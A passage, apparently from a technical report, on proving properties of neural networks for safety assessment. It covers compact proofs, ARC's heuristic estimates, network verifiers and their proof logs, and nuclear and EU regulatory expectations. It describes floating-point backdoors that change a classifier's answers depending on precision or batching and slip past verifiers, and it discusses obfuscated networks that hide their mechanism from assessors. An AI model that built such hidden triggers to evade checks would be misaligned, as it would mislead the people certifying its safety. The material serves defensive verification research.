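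Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can do better, by moving its average for each y into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is never below −1, and the bound is 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". It doubled the accuracy they could prove with a sub-cubic proof:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
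|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| The same, with a general-purpose error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The proof in the last row uses a standard bound on the error of the simplification instead of one designed around the differences between scores, which alone determine the answer. It guarantees a right answer on the equivalent of about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The networks are the same in every row and make the same number of mistakes, so the figures are lower only because those proofs guarantee less.

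*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Accuracy and simplicity conflict, as the table shows.

With four numbers, the exhaustive test is feasible, so a shorter proof is unnecessary. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, for which the exhaustive test would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Using the cubic method, they proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

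Random samples give an estimated accuracy of about 99.5 per cent, so someone interested only in average accuracy would learn more from the sample than from the proof. But a sample leaves some doubt about every input outside it. The proof divides the inputs into groups and bounds the accuracy on each group, so it also gives a bound, though perhaps a poor one, for any other mix of valid inputs, including a mix chosen by an adversary.

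### Why small errors compound

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts they consider unimportant, for example with zeros, and checking whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of the numbers' order on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. That is good evidence that order is unimportant, but the real network still has the effect that was removed. A proof about the real network has to assume that the unexplained parts take the worst values they could have, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

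The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical one. Suppose 10,000 unexplained errors each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually around 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. A proof must allow for 100 unless it can show that some of the errors cancel. Adding up all the errors would give the exact total, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that work.

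In the Max-of-4 networks, a 64 by 64 table determines how much attention each number gets. The table is the product of four smaller matrices. A single pattern, "larger numbers get more", dominates it, with a strength of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next pattern. Replacing the table with its main pattern therefore causes only a small error. To save the work of multiplying the matrices, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four separately. Each simplification caused a small error, but in the worst case these errors combined into one that was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

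They call this problem compounding structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability research won't solve the problem by itself, because there may be nothing more to explain.

More faithful explanations still help tighten the bound. Among proofs of the same kind, networks whose attention came closer to a single pattern had tighter bounds, but this relationship accounted for at most about 41 per cent of the variation.

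### Rearrangements and integrals

Later studies applied the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier, which plays the part of C, works in four steps:

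1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It bounds how much of that lead the real network could lose by deviating from the idealised one.
4. It counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

According to the explanation, the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so the second step needs only one run of that network. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

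The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, and gave a lower bound of about zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 networks did not work as the explanation described. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

An earlier explanation of such networks, by other researchers, gave only vacuous bounds. Its proponents had supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network to which the explanation could not apply, and the results again favored the explanation. For an assessor, a tight bound is therefore much better evidence for an explanation than experiments that agree with it. A vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have been looser than necessary.

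The Max-of-4 networks also lacked a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of artificial neurons found in most transformers. In the MLPs studied so far, each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a 512-neuron MLP layer in a network that adds two numbers and wraps around to 0 at 59, so that 40 + 30 = 11.

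They found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the integral is:

*∫ ReLU[ cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))*

Here φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the error at any point in a rectangle is at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron measures the curve's height. Adding up these errors bounds the total error for all inputs without running the network on any of them.

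In Yip and colleagues' main example, this proved that the layer's output differed from the integral by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to prove how much. They count any error bound below 100 per cent as non-vacuous. The bound is evidence that the layer computes the integral, but it covers only one layer's output and doesn't establish how often the network gives the right answer.

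### A language model with 33 million parameters

In these studies, people had to design a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single list of features. The paper studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories in English.

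The proof follows the error of the crosscoder's description from layer to layer:

*error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n − 1) + new error in layer n*

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the error bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. The crosscoder gave a non-vacuous bound for single MLP layers of the story-writing model, but only a vacuous one for the whole model.

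Much of the new error in an MLP layer arises because several features act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect on a neuron. Penalising this overlap when training the crosscoder raised the share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder described the model, and to 80 per cent with a moderate loss. Training can therefore produce explanations that are easier to prove things about, but so far not easy enough for a whole language model.

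The largest model in this line of research is about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one mechanism in such a model with a small program and verified the result on 1,280 fixed prompts, which proves nothing about the unmodified GPT-2. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described compact proofs and the verification of such circuits as limited to small models.

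### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to bound every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and it is very hard to prove that no hidden structure makes them interact badly.

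Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros in the long run, but without any known reason for a different share, a tenth is the sensible estimate. A heuristic explanation applies the same reasoning to a network. It lists the structure that people or algorithms have found, and a best guess is calculated by treating everything else as random. For the 10,000 small errors above, this would give a total of around 1 instead of 100. ARC produced such an explanation for the Max-of-K networks, and its estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

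To compare heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation*

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. If its outputs were coin tosses, that would be 256 bits of surprise. However, the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate, and it reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

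| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation, which in this case is also a proof, accounts for everything because "X or not X" is always true. The two kinds of surprise correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but here they have the same unit and can be added. Using the total also guards against explanations with enough adjustable details to fit any behaviour.

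ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimate must follow from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC is mainly interested in catastrophes too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that probability, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total.

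ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that for wide networks with random weights, a method that uses no samples is substantially more efficient than sampling. The method passes a statistical description of the inputs through the network one layer at a time. ARC has since started a public contest to improve it.

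Training creates structure in a network that these methods have to take into account. *Low probability estimation* reports that, on language models with one to four layers, ARC's methods for looking inside the network performed better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that didn't look inside. In 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate. He added that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

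An assessor who accepted a heuristic explanation instead of a proof would lose the guarantee that the result doesn't overstate safety. If the three conditions in ARC's example had a common cause, the probability of catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC replies that someone could point out the common cause, and the estimate would then change. The estimate is therefore only as good as the search for structure, and the company seeking approval will often have done that search.

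Leaving a dangerous mechanism out of an interpretability proof can't improve the bound, because C assumes the worst case for anything the producer omits. A heuristic explanation treats whatever is missing as random, so the same omission could make a dangerous network look safe. An assessor couldn't find the gap by reading the explanation, because ARC expects explanations to be as large as the networks and perhaps as incomprehensible.

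ARC wants its estimates to withstand deliberate deception, so it plans to record structure as it forms during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If someone could do this to a network, examining the finished weights would not reveal how it works. An assessor might therefore need access to the training run as well as the finished model. Until ARC solves these problems, a heuristic estimate should count in a safety case as inductive evidence, as test results do, with its own doubts listed.

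### The distance to deployed models

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the story-writing model for which the whole-model bound was vacuous. Another obstacle besides size is that Gross and colleagues' theorem needs a formula that scores each output and a precise distribution of inputs. Each can be written in one line for "find the largest of four numbers", but nobody has written either for a general-purpose assistant.

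A compact proof also needs a detailed and faithful explanation of the network. Gross and colleagues left open whether interpretability research could supply one for large models. They think networks are hard to prove things about mostly for the same reasons they are hard to understand. Even for their one-layer networks, they could shorten the part of the proof about copying only a little. They could see that the network copies the number it attends to, but they couldn't fully explain how its weights do so.

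## Certifying circuits and input regions with network verifiers

A compact proof bounds a network's average accuracy, and it can only be short if someone has explained how the network works. A neural network verifier doesn't require such an explanation. Its user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and the verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1 per cent in each pixel, and the property might be that the network classifies the image as a stop sign. The verifier proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or stops without a result.

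### A network with two neurons

The small network below is adapted from an example in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024). Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

*v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)*
*v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*
*y = 2v₂ − v₁*

Suppose an output y of 1.5 or more would be unsafe. The simplest verifiers use bound propagation, which carries ranges forward through the network. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3, so v₁ does too. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so v₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, which is too high to rule out an unsafe output. The bound is loose because v₂ can only be 1 when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0, and in that case v₁ is 1, not 0.

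The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x₂ − x₁ is at least 0, then v₂ = x₂ − x₁. The output is 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, then v₂ = 0. The output is −v₁, which is at most 0.

So y never exceeds 1, and the network is safe for every input in the region. The neuron v₁ needs no split because 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative. But splitting 30 neurons could produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

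A straight-line bound can sometimes avoid a split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Using this line for v₂ gives y ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁, which is again at most 1. In larger networks the lines fit less well and their errors build up, so the best verifiers start with lines and split cases only where the bound is too weak.

### Circuits that provably agree with the model

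Interpretability researchers often attribute a behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components. They usually test the circuit on sample inputs while fixing all the other components at constant values, such as zero or their average. This is called ablation or patching. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replaced the samples with a verifier in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ.

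Their method offers three guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** The circuit and the model agree to within δ on every input in small regions around chosen images, with the other components fixed at constant values.
- **Patching robustness.** On each chosen image, the circuit still agrees with the model to within δ if the other components take the values that any input in a given region would produce.
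- **Minimality.** The circuit has no superfluous parts, in one of four senses.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate minimality with a network of six components and two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

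| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks the agreement | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit agrees with the model | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality is a weak guarantee. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both does not.

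The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier certifies that the remaining circuit still agrees with the model. This yields a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to an agreeing circuit never breaks the agreement. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when they require both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and the components' possible values can be combined freely. A slower algorithm calculates a lower limit on the size of any agreeing circuit, and in some runs the basic algorithm found a circuit of that size.

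They compared certified circuits with ordinary ones on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, for the others. The results for input robustness were:

| Dataset | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that agree throughout the region | Certified circuit: average size | Average time to certify |
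|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits necessarily agreed with the model throughout the region, because the algorithm keeps only removals that the verifier has approved. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative. In the patching experiments, 33 to 63 per cent of them met the standard, even though they had passed their tests on samples. On average, the ordinary circuits were only about one to three components smaller than the certified ones. Finding an ordinary circuit took less than a second, while certification in the patching experiments took 3 to 90 minutes.

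### What an auditor may infer from agreement

Suppose a developer proves that a 30-filter circuit from a traffic-sign model matches the full model to within 0.5 points on every score, for all images in small regions around 100 photographs. The gap between any two scores then differs by at most 1 point between the circuit and the model. If the circuit scores "stop" more than 1 point above every other answer throughout a region, the model also answers "stop" there. In general, if every score matches to within δ, a property proved about the circuit with a margin of more than 2δ also holds for the model.

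The auditor can't conclude that the answer is right, because the circuit and the model may make the same mistake. The proof also doesn't cover a new photograph of the same sign from another angle, since most of its pixels would change by more than the region allows.

Agreement also does not establish that the circuit is the model's actual mechanism. In the XOR example, v₁ alone and the pair v₂, v₄ are both subset-minimal circuits that reproduce the model exactly. Someone who saw only the pair might conclude that the model's answer depends on x₁, which it never does. An argument that a model ignores or relies on a feature therefore needs more evidence than one agreeing circuit.

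The circuit may be unnecessary for verifying a plain safety property. The verifier has to analyse the full model together with a copy of the circuit, and if it can do that, it can often check the property on the model directly. The circuit is mainly useful as an explanation that might help people predict the model's behaviour elsewhere, but the proof doesn't cover those predictions.

### Proof logs and their checkers

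The circuit results depend on the verifier α,β-CROWN being correct, and verifiers are large programs that can give wrong answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track. Most of these failures came from a single tool with a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one failure. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created with Claude Code in two months, came second and had none.

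A competition can expose a false proof only if someone knows the right answer or finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties of two image-classifying transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks on this benchmark, although it lost marks for ten answers on others. If ACT had produced checkable proofs, others could have checked its results on the 77 properties that the next best tool did not prove.

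The verifier Marabou can produce them. When a network is unsafe, the evidence is a counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network. When it is safe, Marabou writes a proof log containing a tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers that exposes a contradiction. In the two-neuron network, suppose that y is at least 1.5 and that x₂ − x₁ is at least 0. The network's equations are then:

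*y − 2v₂ + v₁ = 0*
*v₂ − x₂ + x₁ = 0*
*v₁ − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0*

Multiplying the equations by 1, 2 and −1 and adding them gives y + 4x₁ − x₂ = 0. But y is at least 1.5, x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at least 0.5 and cannot equal 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker only has to multiply, add, compare, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

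The difficulty is the number of cases a certificate must cover. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports certificates for 113 of 180 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The certificates contained 1.46 million final cases, an average of about 13,000 each. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), proof size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary steps. The best of these reduced proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent on average.

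*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. In the experiments in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker could not confirm the contradiction in 77 final cases. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a checker called Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic, and proved that the multipliers it accepts establish a contradiction. They proved only some of the properties needed to show that it handles the tree of cases correctly. Imarabou is also slower than Marabou's checker and does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

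*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built on Marabou. It writes proofs in a standard format, which an independent program called Carcara can check. Carcara has not been proved correct, but it uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier. Carcara accepted more than 99 per cent of PICID's proofs. PICID gave a wrong answer to one question, and the proof for that answer marked the steps that might have caused the error.

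An assessor who receives such a proof should look for two gaps. When PICID cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a "hole", and the proof is incomplete until someone fills every hole. The proof also starts from equations that PICID has derived from the network and simplified, and no proof covers the derivation or the simplification. In proof-carrying code, the consumer avoids a similar problem by generating the formula to be proved itself. Here, the assessor would need an independent way to confirm that the equations describe the submitted network.

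### Real numbers and the network that runs

Even with a perfect checker and exact arithmetic, the proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Libraries order additions to suit the hardware and the number of inputs they process at once.

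Numerical error can invalidate a verifier's result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding error to find examples that proved two verifiers unsound. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues made verifiers return wrong results by triggering numerical errors in the optimisation software they relied on. More careful verifiers can avoid such errors, but they may still prove the wrong property.

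Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, demonstrated this with backdoors that depend on where a network runs. They gave a digit classifier extra neurons that compute sums like the one above and change the network's answers if the result is unexpected. One version was right on 98.11 per cent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another version, run on a graphics processor, was right on 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten at once.

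Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations. All ten detected the backdoor that depended on the number of images, but none detected the one that depended on precision. Six missed another backdoor, which was triggered by a different software library. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the proof would still have been about the real-number network.

In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly and matters only when two answers are almost tied. An assessor who receives a network from a company seeking approval can't rely on honesty, and has several possible remedies:

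- **Fix the arithmetic.** Szász and colleagues prove that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order, precision and rounding. But *TAO* (2025) notes that making computations reproducible costs considerable speed and engineering effort. The certificate would also cover only that configuration, so a new processor or library could invalidate it.
- **Allow for rounding.** A textbook bound limits the error in a sum of n numbers, in any order, to about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their sizes in 32-bit arithmetic. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ this is about 4, so the result could be anything from −3 to 5. A verifier that allowed for this would not overlook the backdoor, but the wider bounds would also make ordinary networks harder to verify. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for certificates that limit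 how fast a network's output can change with its input.
- **Verify the program.** *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as floating-point software instead of a real-valued function.
- **Use fixed-point arithmetic.** Numbers then have a fixed number of digits after the point, which gives rounding errors a known limit. Additions also give the same result in any order unless they overflow.

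Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original conditions exactly on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict may still depend on how the computer runs the network.

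### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller is stable within a region | 80 of 80 |
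| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings stay close to physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
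| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG-16, though some of these allowed only one pixel to change. It settled slightly more than half of the questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Those transformers had two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The competition did not require a proof log for any of these results, though the organisers want to require one eventually.

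Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition was trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. It classified 57.19 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.49 per cent.

The benchmark closest to a chatbot uses sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The verifier considers every point in a box that contains the numbers for several known paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 verification queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces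 its input.

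## What regulators ask of formal evidence

A proof about a neural network helps its producer only if an assessor gives it weight. AI regulators have written little about when they would give a proof weight, but nuclear regulators have written a good deal. The most explicit text is the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of 11 regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, including Britain, Germany, China and South Korea. It covers the most critical software in a plant, such as the program that shuts down the reactor. All members agree on the rules that use "shall", and most support those that use "should".

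The common position isn't law. In *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025), a safety consultant points out that the United States and France are not members. Meeting the common position would also not be enough for any national regulator, because it contains only what all members agree on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the 2022 edition as a technical reference for its staff, *(Availability of) An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (Birla and Carte, 2026).

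The 2026 edition revised the chapters on formal methods, tools and independent assessment. It also states that its positions "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, in nuclear plants. A neural network must therefore meet the same requirements as conventional software, but the task force does not explain how it could.

### Agreeing on the evidence first

At the start of a project, the regulator and the licensee (the company responsible for the plant) must agree on a safety demonstration plan. The plan lists the types of evidence, when the licensee will produce each one, and how each helps show that the system is safe. The task force requires evidence about the product, the process that created it, and the competence of the people involved. A proof about the product does not cover the process or the people. The demonstration also "involves more than a code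 correctness proof" because safety depends on installation, calibration and maintenance.

The task force warns against attempts to "juggle with assumptions", in which an applicant reinterprets the premises about the system or its possible accidents to make the system look safer. An early plan makes this harder, because the applicant can't wait to see which theorem is provable and then present it as the safety requirement. The plan can also save work. Licensees have sometimes found that they could drop evidence they would normally have produced, because no claim in the plan depended on it.

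### Seven conditions on a formal method

The chapter on formal methods begins with their benefits, such as proving that a system can never reach an unsafe state, and then explains how the methods can mislead. Each kind of analysis covers only some aspects of a system. A proof can only show agreement with a reference, and that reference may not match what the plant needs. Engineers from other disciplines may be unable to follow the notation. Some requirements, such as ease of maintenance, cannot be expressed formally, so people may overlook them.

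The task force therefore sets seven conditions, here in shortened form:

1. Credit depends on the specific evidence that the method produced and on its contribution to the safety demonstration.
2. A formal specification must meet the same rules as any other statement of requirements, and other means must cover whatever it can't express.
3. The licensee must document all other limits of the descriptions, methods and tools.
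4. The licensee must justify the choice of method and tools for the intended use.
5. There must be objective evidence of successful use "in a prior application with comparable properties".
6. The licensee must document the procedures and constraints for using the method and tools.
7. The formalism used for the requirements must be unambiguous, and all technical staff involved must be able to understand it.

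Under the first condition, the statement "we used formal verification" earns no credit by itself. The infusion pump's array proof would earn credit for the reads from the dose table, but not for the doses themselves.

The seventh condition applies to the specification, not the proof. The 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote for open-source libraries would not violate it, but a ten-line theorem in Lean would if the plant's electrical engineers couldn't read it. The task force recommends explanations in ordinary language and tools that "animate" a specification by running it on examples. Animating the first specification of safeDose, for example, would let a nurse see that it allows a result of 0 for any request.

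### Tools, outside assessors and bought-in software

The chapter on tools covers compilers, static analysers and theorem provers. The evidence a tool needs depends on its effect on the software and on whether another tool or process would catch its mistakes. By this rule, an AI system that searches for proofs needs little qualification if a reliable checker examines every proof it finds, but the checker needs much more.

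Users must understand a tool's built-in assumptions. If they change versions of a tool that the safety demonstration depends on, they must analyse the effect. Vendors must tell users about every anomaly they discover. Lean's developers did this for their soundness bugs in 2026, but a script released with a research paper normally comes with no such promise.

Independent assessors must be competent, belong to a different organisation from the supplier, and have had no part in developing or buying the system. They decide the scope of their own work. The task force requires them to assess the final version of the software and, where practicable, to use different tools from the developer's. If they use the same tools, they must justify doing so and try to vary how they use them. For a Lean proof, a different tool could be a second checker, though the false Collatz proof showed that two checkers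 can accept the same false proof. For a neural network, the final version means the deployed weights in the deployed number format, because a backdoor like those of Szász and colleagues can depend on the arithmetic.

A plant operator that bought a trained network would also have to follow the chapter on pre-existing software. In a safety system, such software gets the same assessment as new software. If it has no specification, someone must reverse-engineer the full specification and the necessary details of the design before these regulators will accept the software. Mechanistic interpretability attempts something similar for neural networks, but it is still a research problem for AI developers.

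### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act mainly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that have not signed must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The rules became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable a year later for older ones, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

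The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case in substance, but the code doesn't use that term or require a structure of claims and arguments.

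The list of conditions would suit a proof well, because a provider could write, for example, that the theorem no longer applies after further training or in a different number format. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines the justification, the provider must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model.

The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, but no formal proof. The list isn't exhaustive, and evaluations only have to meet three general standards:

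- **Reproducibility.** A certificate does very well here, because anyone who runs the checker on the same file should get the same answer.
- **Internal validity.** Some of the suggested signs, such as a large enough sample, don't apply to a proof about every input.
- **External validity.** Results must be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test environment. Providers can support this by documenting how that environment differs from real use, and for a proof the list of premises would do much of that work.

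The code comes closest to mentioning formal proof in its list of safety mitigations, which includes techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". The 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI used the same phrase, and Bengio, who co-wrote it, chaired one of the code's working groups. A provider that relied on such a technique would still have to evaluate how well it works, including under attack.

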